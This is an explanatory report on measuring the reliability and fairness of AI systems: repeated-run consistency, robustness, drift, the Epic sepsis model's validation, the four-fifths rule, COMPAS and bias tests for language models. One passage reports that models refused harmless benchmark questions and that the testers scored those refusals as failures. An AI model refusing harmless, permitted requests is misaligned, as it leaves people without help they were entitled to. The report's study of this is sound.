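Two AI systems can have the same average success rate but very different chances of succeeding every time. Suppose one AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) has a 90% chance of success on every run, independent of the other runs. Its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. A second agent always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Its average is also 90%, but its chance of completing a randomly chosen task eight times in a row is 90%. The second agent is easier to manage because its users can learn which task not to give it.

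Researchers use two measures of success over repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Pass@k suits work in which someone can easily check the attempts and keep a good one, such as writing code that has to pass a test. Pass^k is more relevant to an applicant, who usually gets only one decision and does not want it to depend on chance. A conventional statistical model gives the same CV the same score every time, but a language model may not. Rabanser and colleagues turned off the random sampling of words wherever the model allowed it, but results still varied between runs of the same task.

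Repeating runs reveals inconsistency but can't replace a broad set of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the variance of an average success rate into two parts:

variance = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ runs per task) ÷ number of tasks

Repeating each task more times reduces only the part of the uncertainty that comes from luck within a task. In one of their examples, an agent has a 20% chance of success on three-quarters of tasks and an 80% chance on the rest, so its average is 35%. If a tester does 1,000 runs in total, split into ten runs of each of 100 tasks, the formula gives a 95% margin of about 5.7 percentage points. Running 1,000 different tasks once each reduces the margin to about 3 points, but the tester learns nothing about consistency. Milletarì and Kundu add that no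 number of attempts can correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

The most recent large test of consistency, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), uses 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting mugs in a picture, following simple rules and reading a chart. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that change details such as names or layout. The Google team ran each question six times on 18 models to estimate the chance that a model would answer every question in a family correctly four times, giving 16 correct answers out of 16.

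The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the 16-out-of-16 measure they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. All five solved every family at least once. Small differences in single-try accuracy became large when models had to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the 16-out-of-16 measure.

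If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The leading models did much better because their errors clustered on certain questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every run, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Models from different companies also tended to fail on the same variant of a question. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. An organisation that uses one company's model to check another's may therefore catch fewer errors than it expects.

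Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. On the lower effort setting, Gemini 4 Carbon lost 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3 on vision. Scores also depended on how failure was defined. Kelly and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as a failure because the questions are harmless. Counting refusals and other missing answers as correct would raise Claude Opus 5.5's score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

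The team kept only questions that at least one of an earlier group of models had got wrong, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. The comparison with people is also incomplete. Individual volunteers got 91% of the original questions right on one attempt, less than the best models scored on the full set, and nobody tested whether people could get 16 right in a row.

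Agents show larger drops, at least on business tasks. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 tasks such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. They checked whether the agent had left the right records in the company's database and changed nothing else.

| Model | Average success on one run | Success on at least one of 20 runs | Success on all 20 runs |
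|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | – | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | – | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Someone who saw only the 89.4% figure would think Qwen3.8-27B was nearly ready for use. Many of the failed runs also ended normally after making valid changes to the database, so an employer couldn't have found them by looking for error messages.

*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models as agents on 73 tasks involving aircraft emergency procedures, with three runs per task. In 31% of model-task pairs, the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. Two models had similar average success rates, 58.9% and 59.4%, but the first succeeded on all three runs in 50.7% of tasks and the second in 42.5%.

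Consistency is closely related to accuracy but distinct from it. A perfectly accurate model is also perfectly consistent, and ranking the 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* by single-try accuracy gives almost the same order as ranking them by the stricter measure. But the order can change, as it did with the two emergency-procedure models, and the size of the drop is hard to guess from the average, as in the business tasks. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over that time, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

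Their consistency score for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)². A system that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Consistency is therefore worth reporting only alongside accuracy.

### Robustness to changed inputs

A robustness test changes something that shouldn't affect the answer and checks whether performance drops. Rabanser and colleagues rephrased the instructions, altered formats such as dates and field names, and made the agent's software tools fail 20% of the time. They scored each test as accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1. Most models handled failing tools and altered formats well but varied widely in how they handled rephrased instructions, which is odd because a person would find rephrasing much easier to deal with.

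For the hiring tool, the provider could have a chatbot reword all 1,000 CVs without changing any facts, so that the same people remain qualified. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, the robustness score is 0.72 ÷ 0.80, or 0.9. This score can understate the change. Suppose the tool now misjudges 140 people it had judged correctly, and correctly judges 60 it had misjudged. The number of correct decisions falls by only 80, but 200 people, a fifth of the applicants, got a different decision because of the wording of their CVs. The provider should report the number of changed decisions as well as the score.

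Testers can also run a system under harsher conditions than they expect in use, for instance by corrupting the data. Pan and colleagues recommend this for finding rare, severe failures that random testing would probably miss. The results show which conditions make the system fail, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use.

### A sepsis model at new hospitals

The most demanding robustness test is to run the system in a new place on later data. The best-known example involves a model that warns clinicians which patients are at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites.

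*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes. Its AUROC was 0.63, with a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.64, so sampling error can't explain the low figure. At the cut-off the team studied, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time.

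Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the study's researchers, who did not think Epic's analysis was wrong but considered its definition, based on billing codes, imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The results also depended on the timing of the data. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model did no better than a coin toss when it was given only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or tests.

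*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the original model at other hospitals produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three of the studies and found an overall AUROC of 0.65.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. It performed better than the original at every site. To compare the sites, they chose the cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

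| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Cut-off (0 to 100) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The study therefore advises every hospital to test the model locally.

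These figures come from counting each visit as one case. If every 15-minute score over the whole hospital stay is counted separately, the AUROC falls to 0.72 at Michigan and 0.76 at Emory. A nurse who responds to each alert would probably care more about the lower figures. The study also had to leave out some patients, because the model gives no dependable score in the first hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model as of August 2025.

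### Drift after release

A test result can go out of date even if nobody touches the system. Drift is a change over time in the incoming data, or in the relationship between the data and the outcome, that can make a model perform differently. The population stability index, which lenders have long used to monitor credit scores, measures how far a distribution has moved since testing:

index = sum over all bands of (share now − share at testing) × ln(share now ÷ share at testing)

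Suppose the hiring tool's scores fall into three bands.

| Score band | At testing | Six months later | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 25% | −0.15 × ln(0.625) = 0.07 |
| Middle | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| High | 25% | 40% | 0.15 × ln(1.6) = 0.07 |

The index is 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate change worth looking into, and a value above 0.25 means a large change. These limits ignore sample size. With ten bands and only 100 new applicants, chance alone would produce an index of about 0.1.

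The index shows that scores have risen but not why. Perhaps stronger candidates are applying, and the tool may be working well. Or perhaps applicants now write their CVs with a chatbot, and the tool is giving higher scores to more polished writing. The index can also stay at zero while the tool gets worse. If the job changes and requires different skills, the same applicants will get the same scores, but those scores will be wrong.

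Only real outcomes can show whether the tool still performs as it did in the test. To collect outcomes for rejected applicants also, the employer can interview a small random sample of them without telling the interviewers who was rejected. If the tool's performance has not changed, about 8 of 50 sampled applicants should be qualified. The margin of error is wide, about 10 percentage points either way, but it narrows as the employer adds new samples each year.

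A system in use can also change the outcomes it is checked against. The 2026 sepsis study counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. The researchers found that the overall rate of sepsis had not changed after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

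A new model version, prompt or software tool from the provider can invalidate earlier results, so Pan and colleagues advise documenting every such change and retesting the affected parts. An employer that buys a tool built on another company's language model should therefore ask whether it will hear about updates before they happen. The employer also needs to plan how it will respond to monitoring results. For example, it can decide beforehand that if the index rises above 0.25, recruiters will read all the CVs until someone has found the cause. This avoids a debate about what to do during a busy hiring season.

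### Do benchmarks predict performance in use?

A benchmark is a standard test that lets people compare many models on the same tasks. Researchers have little evidence on whether benchmark scores predict performance in a particular workplace. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which examines 56 benchmarks and 53 models, notes that few benchmarks, if any, come with evidence that they measure the ability they name. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the link between academic scores and practical usefulness as still largely unknown, and *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that average scores can hide failures that affect under-represented groups and novice users.

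The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developers may have trained many models on data from the benchmarks used to test them, which raises scores without raising ability. Kelly and colleagues kept 432 of their 544 questions private to limit this.

Benchmarks are still useful for ruling models out. If a model can't reliably read a simple chart, there is little point in paying for a trial in which it reads medical charts. Benchmarks are much weaker evidence that a system is good enough for a high-risk use, because whether it is good enough depends on the local population, the cut-off and what people do with the output.

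Epic's two sepsis models show how hard it is to judge a model's reliability from its developer's figures. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the original, but independent studies averaged 0.65. For the second version, it reported 0.83 to 0.86, roughly in line with the 0.82 to 0.92 that independent researchers found. A hospital could not have told from Epic's figures alone which were accurate, and it could not have used even the accurate ones to choose a cut-off or estimate the number of false alarms.

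A local test is the obvious choice for a large hospital, which sees thousands of patients a month. It is much harder for an employer with 40 applicants a year, which would need about six years to collect the 250 cases required for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Such an employer has to rely on the provider's tests or pool its results with those of similar employers, and in either case someone has to check that the applicants are comparable.

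## How is discrimination by an AI system measured?

Testers measure disparities between groups, and a court or regulator decides whether a disparity is unlawful. Testers can compare groups in many ways, and a system can do well on one comparison and badly on another.

### Five ways to compare groups

In the table below, P(advanced given qualified) means the probability that the tool advances a qualified applicant. Each measure requires a probability of this kind to be the same in every group.

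| Measure | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(advanced) | 50% | 38% | Fails |
| Equal true positive rates | P(advanced given qualified) | 80% | 80% | Passes |
| Equalised odds | P(advanced given qualified) and P(advanced given unqualified) | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Passes |
| Predictive parity | P(qualified given advanced) | 80% | 63% | Fails |
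| Calibration within groups | P(qualified given a score of s), which must also equal s | 20% at a score of 10%, 80% at a score of 85% | 10% at a score of 10%, 63% at a score of 85% | Fails |

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, regardless of who is qualified. This helps when nobody trusts the records of who was qualified, but a tool could also meet the requirement by choosing carefully from group A and picking the same share of group B at random.

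*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed the two measures based on error rates. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so it protects only qualified applicants. A tool could satisfy it by advancing 80% of the qualified people in each group, while advancing half of the unqualified people in group A and hardly any in group B. Equalised odds rules this out by also requiring equal false positive rates.

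Without predictive parity, recruiters may notice that shortlisted people from group B are qualified less often, and start to discount everyone from that group.

Calibration within groups applies the same idea to every score. In the earlier example, the tool gave 10% to everyone it rejected and 85% to everyone it advanced. The lower score is about right for group B but half the true figure for group A. The higher score is 5 percentage points too high for group A and 22 for group B. The average calibration error does not show this pattern because it is nearly the same in both groups, at 7.5 points in group A and 8.5 in group B.

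### Fairness to individuals

Group averages can be equal even if a system treats particular people arbitrarily. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, expressed this as a limit:

difference in treatment between two people ≤ distance between them

If the distance between applicants runs from 0 to 1, two applicants who are 0.05 apart may differ by at most 5 percentage points in their chances of an interview. A fixed cut-off breaks this limit because the tool always advances an applicant just above it and always rejects a nearly identical one just below. An employer could solve that by drawing lots among borderline applicants, with better odds for higher scores. Deciding how to measure distance is harder. If a degree from a famous university counts as a large difference, and hardly anyone in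 group B has one, the tool can treat the groups very differently and still satisfy the definition.

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness*, requires the decision to stay the same if the person had belonged to another group:

P(advanced, for this applicant) = P(advanced, for the same applicant had they belonged to the other group)

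Changing only the name on a CV is a rough version of this test. If belonging to group B made an applicant less likely to attend a certain university, the same person born into group A might have gone there, so the tester has to change the university too. This requires a causal model of how group membership affects people's lives. Two experts can build different models that fit the data equally well, and so disagree about whether the tool is fair.

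### The four-fifths rule

The best-known measure in American hiring is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

For group B, the ratio is 38 ÷ 50, or 0.76. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, in which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) and three other federal agencies said they would generally regard such a ratio as evidence of "adverse impact", which an employer then has to justify.

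The agencies intended the four-fifths rule as a screen to help them decide which employers to investigate. An employer whose procedure had no adverse impact also didn't have to pay for a study showing that the procedure predicts job performance. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that software developers often mistake the ratio for a legal test. Courts have generally declined to treat it as decisive, so an employer may not have to justify its procedure when the ratio is below 0.80, and may still have to when it is higher. Even when the disparity is convincing, the employer can defend the procedure by showing that it is related to the job.

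The guidelines contain several exceptions. A smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged people in one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a special recruitment campaign brought in unusual applicants. For example, if the employer had advertised heavily to group B and attracted 150 people without the necessary experience, group B's selection rate would fall even though the tool hadn't changed.

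The agencies also normally look at the whole hiring process before its parts. Suppose the employer interviews everyone the tool advances, then hires 60 people from group A and 36 from group B. That is 10% of group A's applicants and 9% of group B's, a ratio of 0.90, so the agencies would not usually examine the tool separately. Courts are stricter. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer cannot defend an earlier stage that has a disparate impact by pointing to a balanced final result.

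The ratio also depends on whether the tester compares acceptances or rejections, and it doesn't show how large the gap between groups is. The tool rejects 50% of group A and 62% of group B, so a tester who compared rejections would get a ratio of 0.81 and find nothing wrong. An employer that advanced 5% of group A and 3.8% of group B would have the same 0.76 ratio as the invented tool, although the gap would be only 1.2 percentage points instead of 12.

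The guidelines may soon be rescinded. A Justice Department opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), described them in June as "still in effect today" but unconstitutional, objecting especially to their requirements for validity studies. In early July the EEOC listed their rescission among its planned rules, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, but by early December the EEOC had not announced that it had completed the rescission. The federal government's personnel office has already removed references to the guidelines from its own rules. In *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*,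 NT Lakis expects this change to have limited effect on private employers. Rescission would remove the 0.80 threshold from federal guidance but would not stop courts from using the statistical tests they already prefer.

### Could the gap be due to chance?

The impact ratio doesn't account for sample size. Raghavan and Kim give the example of a firm with ten male and ten female applicants that hires three men and two women. The ratio is 0.67, well below four-fifths, even though five jobs can't be split more evenly between the two groups. If the firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated adverse impact against men.

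A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true selection rates were equal. For two groups, a common version is:

z = (rate in A − rate in B) ÷ √[r × (1 − r) × (1 ÷ number in A + 1 ÷ number in B)]

Here r is the overall selection rate. By convention, a gap is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

| Applicants in A and B | Advanced | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z |
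|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 400 | 300 and 152 | 50% and 38% | 0.76 | 3.7 |
| 60 and 40 | 30 and 15 | 50% and 37.5% | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| 6,000 and 4,000 | 3,000 and 1,800 | 50% and 45% | 0.90 | 4.9 |

Chance would produce a gap like the one in the first row about once in 5,000 tests. The second row has a slightly worse ratio, but chance would produce such a gap about 22% of the time, and advancing one more person from group B would raise the ratio to 0.80. The third row passes the four-fifths rule even though the evidence of a real gap is stronger than in the first row.

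False alarms are common in small samples. If the tool really selected 45% of both groups, one group's selection rate would still fall below four-fifths of the other's in roughly 30% of samples of 60 and 40 people. With 600 and 400 people, this would happen about 0.2% of the time. An early study, *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, found that the rule can lead to large errors in both directions. In the simulations in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, the rule often indicated adverse impact where the groups did not differ, and adding significance tests removed many of these false alarms. Raghavan and Kim note that the EEOC also warned, in *Title VII and AI* (2023), on hiring tools that use AI, that the rule was no substitute for a significance test.

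American courts have used Fisher's exact test and the chi-squared test, which for two groups is equivalent to the z-test above. Fisher's test suits small samples because it calculates the exact probability of each possible division of the selected people between the groups.

A statistically significant gap can be small. With 600,000 and 400,000 applicants, a gap of 0.3 percentage points would be significant, which is why some courts also consider practical importance. Groups can also differ even when a test finds no significant gap. The tool's measured true positive rate is 80% in both groups, but the test included only 300 qualified people from group A and 120 from group B. The 95% margin of error for the difference is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 300 + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 120), or about 8.5 points, so the tool could be 8 points worse at finding qualified people in group B.

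### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these measures concerned COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to re-offend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with records of new charges against them over the next two years. A "positive" here is a prediction that someone will re-offend, so a false positive harms the defendant, whereas a false positive from the hiring tool gives an applicant an interview.

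| COMPAS in Broward County | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS risk tool was biased, because Black defendants who did not re-offend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not re-offend to have a higher-risk label. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that the label meant about the same for both groups, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with that label did re-offend. Both sides had their figures right, but ProPublica was judging the tool by equalised odds and Northpointe by predictive parity.

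### Why the measures conflict

The conflict follows from the definitions. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates and PPV for precision. The tool produces N × p × TPR true positives and N × (1 − p) × FPR false positives. The ratio of false to true positives must also equal (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, because PPV is the share of positives that are true. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives:

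FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B it is 0.43 × 0.58 × 0.8, also 20%.

Suppose the provider wants to raise precision in group B to 80%, as in group A, and keep the true positive rate at 80%. The formula gives a false positive rate of 8.6% for group B, so equalised odds fails. The tool would advance 24 unqualified people from group B instead of 56, lowering the group's selection rate to 30% and its impact ratio to 0.60. The provider can't keep the false positive rate at 20%, because group B would then need a true positive rate of 187%.

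Equal selection rates would limit the tool's precision in group B. To advance 50% of the group, the tool would have to choose 200 people when only 120 are qualified, so at most 60% of those chosen could be qualified.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, used this formula to prove that when base rates differ between groups, a tool with equal precision across them cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. The proof assumes that the tool makes some false positive errors and catches at least some true cases.

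Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. A score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for qualified people, and equal average scores across groups for unqualified people.

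The proof starts from calibration, which makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate p. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x that of unqualified people. Then p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, so x = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − y). If x and y are the same in two groups with different values of p, the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, so the tool would have to give every qualified person a score of 100% and everyone else zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

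Other combinations of fairness criteria are still possible when base rates differ. The invented tool satisfies equalised odds. A provider could also achieve both demographic parity and predictive parity by advancing 30% of each group with a precision of 80%, but the tool would then advance 80% of the qualified people in group B and only 48% of those in group A.

### Which measure should a tester use?

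A common reply to these results is that the measure should depend on the harm at stake. A false prediction of re-offending can keep someone in jail, so the false positive rate matters most to that person. In emergency triage, the worst error is to miss a patient who needs urgent care, so the true positive rate matters more. Selection rates are a sensible choice for job advertising, because anyone can benefit from seeing an advertisement.

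This helps, but one decision can harm several people in different ways. Qualified applicants and recruiters care about different measures, and a group that employers have long excluded from an occupation may care most about how many of its members get interviews. The law doesn't always settle which measure to use. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers to look for biases but doesn't name a metric. Davenport (2025), who leads the group drafting the European bias standard, shows in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* that in June 2025 the standard's outline still had "help welcomed" beside its section on measures.

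The recorded outcomes may themselves be biased, which would distort every measure in the first table except demographic parity. The COMPAS data recorded new charges, so if police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, the base rates partly reflect that difference in policing.

In the hiring example, suppose biased supervisors underrated 40 qualified people in group B, so the records show 120 qualified applicants out of 400 when there were actually 160. Suppose also that the tool, trained on the same ratings, advanced 8 of those 40, the same 20% rate as for others recorded as unqualified. It would then have advanced 104 of the 160 qualified people, a true positive rate of 65%, while the test reported 80%. The tool would appear to satisfy equalised odds but would miss qualified people in group B nearly twice as often as in group A.

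Selection rates don't have this weakness, but they can't show whether a gap reflects a real difference in qualifications. They are also easy to game. The provider could raise the impact ratio to 0.80 by advancing eight more people from group B at random. Only 24 of the 248 people the tool rejected from that group are qualified, so probably only about one of the eight would be. Raghavan and Kim recommend that developers combine selection-rate tests with other measures, since developers have information while building a tool that a court reviewing it later does not. It seems right for the provider to report each group's selection rate, both error rates and precision, and to explain which it prioritized and why.

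### Overlapping groups

NIST's Playbook recommends breaking results down by race, age, gender, ethnicity, ability and region. Doing this for one characteristic at a time can hide a gap. Suppose the hiring tool's results by sex were as follows.

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 165 of 300 (55%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 50% |
| Group B | 52 of 200 (26%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 38% |
| All | 217 of 500 (43%) | 235 of 500 (47%) | 45% |

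The impact ratio for women is 0.92, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule for sex. The ratio for group B is 0.76, which is below the four-fifths threshold, but the low ratio comes from the women in the group. Their ratio is 0.47 compared with the women in group A, while men in group B do better than men in group A. The search for a cause should therefore start with the women in group B, rather than with something that affects everyone in the group.

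Breaking results down by several characteristics at once leaves few people in each group. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 combinations, or about 33 applicants each in a test of 1,000. The margin of error for a selection rate in a group that size is about 17 percentage points. Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If there were no real gaps, 30 independent tests at the 5% level would still have a 79% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The tester can compensate by requiring a z-score of about 3.1 instead of 1.96, but will then miss more of the real gaps.

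One solution is to decide before the test which combinations of characteristics matter most, for instance because earlier complaints came from older women. Another is to collect more data. The 1978 guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere when an employer's own numbers are too small.

### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

All these comparisons require data on applicants' protected characteristics, which people often prefer not to give. If 40 of the 248 rejected applicants in group B left the question blank, the group's recorded selection rate would be 152 out of 360, or 42%. The impact ratio would rise from 0.76 to 0.84 without any change in the tool's decisions.

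Employers and providers may also lack this data or need special permission to use it. EU law treats ethnic origin, health and religion as special-category data, which providers may use to detect and correct bias only under strict conditions. Under the 1978 US guidelines, employers should keep records of how their selection procedures affect people by race, sex and ethnic group. If an employer does not keep these records and has few workers from a group, the agencies may infer that its process had an adverse impact.

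According to Seyfarth, these record-keeping duties and the annual workforce reports to the EEOC have been the legal basis for collecting such data from applicants and employees. The EEOC plans to abolish the record-keeping duties. In December 2026 it voted 2–1 to end the reports on workers' race and sex (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex*, 2026). Testers may therefore have to rely more on inference.

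A common American method for inferring ethnicity, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(group given surname and place) is proportional to P(group given surname) × P(place given group)

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 40% to group A, and that 1% of group B live in the applicant's neighbourhood, compared with 0.25% of group A. The weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for group B and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 for group A, so the applicant's chance of belonging to group B is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. The method assumes that, within a group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

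Errors in these inferences that are unrelated to the tool's decisions usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose the method misclassifies 20% of group B as group A and 10% of group A as group B. The measured selection rates become 48% and 40%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.82, which is above the 0.8 warning threshold of the four-fifths rule.

But errors can also make a disparity look larger. Suppose the method misclassifies only the 80 members of group B who live in mostly group A neighbourhoods, and the tool advances half of them because they tend to have attended better-funded schools. The other 320 have a selection rate of 35%, so the measured ratio is 0.70. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) analyses when assigning people to their most likely group overestimates or underestimates the disparity, and proposes instead weighting each person by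 their probability of belonging to each group. This removes some of the errors, but not those that arise when the tool's decisions are related to the names and addresses used to infer group membership.

A tester who infers people's groups from their names and addresses can check the inferences on a sample of people who have stated their own group, with separate checks for those the tool advanced and those it rejected. Even if the inferences are accurate enough for averages, they are a poor basis for decisions about individuals. In many places, names and addresses also give little information about disability or religion.

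### Systems that write text

The group measures need a decision or a score. A language model that summarises CVs for a recruiter may produce neither, but its summaries can still affect who gets an interview. The most direct test is to compare groups' selection rates after recruiters have read the summaries. This captures the effect on applicants, but it can't separate the model's bias from the recruiters'.

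A paired test can isolate the model. The tester gives it each of 200 CVs twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. Reviewers who can't see the names then read each summary and decide whether they would interview the person. Suppose they reach the same decision on both versions of 156 CVs. For 30 CVs they would interview only the version with the group A name, and for 14 only the version with the group B name. Only the 44 disagreements help to show which way the model leans:

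z = (30 − 14) ÷ √(30 + 14) = 2.4

CVs with group A names received 16 more interviews per 200, a difference of 8 percentage points that is significant at the 5% level.

Some disagreements would occur even if the model ignored names, because a language model's output varies between runs. The tester can measure this variation by giving the model some CVs twice with the same name. If identical CVs produce just as many disagreements, randomness can explain the total of 44 but not the 30 to 14 split, because random disagreements would tend to split about evenly. The test should also use many names from each group, since a single name may suggest age or social class too.

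Large tests often use a second language model to rate the text, because human reviewers are slow and expensive. The rating model may also be biased, so the tester should compare a sample of its ratings with human judgments and run a paired test on it.

Generated text can also disadvantage people in ways that changing names doesn't reveal. A chatbot that answers applicants' questions might give less accurate answers to people who write in a dialect, or refuse their requests more often. Testers can ask it questions with known answers and count the errors and refusals for each group of users. They can also look for differences in content, such as reference letters that praise men for ability and women for being helpful.

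Prompts used to test for discrimination have to resemble real use. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared standard tests of gender bias, which look at a model's choice of a single word, with longer outputs such as bedtime stories and language exercises. Results on the standard tests did not predict which models would show the least bias in the longer texts. An employer that wants to know whether a model summarises CVs fairly should therefore test it on CVs, with the instructions its recruiters use.

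## What have tests of hiring, lending and health systems found, and can disparities be reduced?

Researchers have repeatedly found disparities in AI systems used for hiring, lending and health care, but the size and even the direction of a disparity can change with the model, the task and the wording of the prompt. Developers have reduced disparities most successfully when they found a specific cause, such as a training target that measured the wrong thing.

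### Two early audits

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that classify a person's gender from a photograph. They found that two standard sets of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so a system could do well on them while often failing on darker-skinned people. On a new set balanced by gender and skin type, error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

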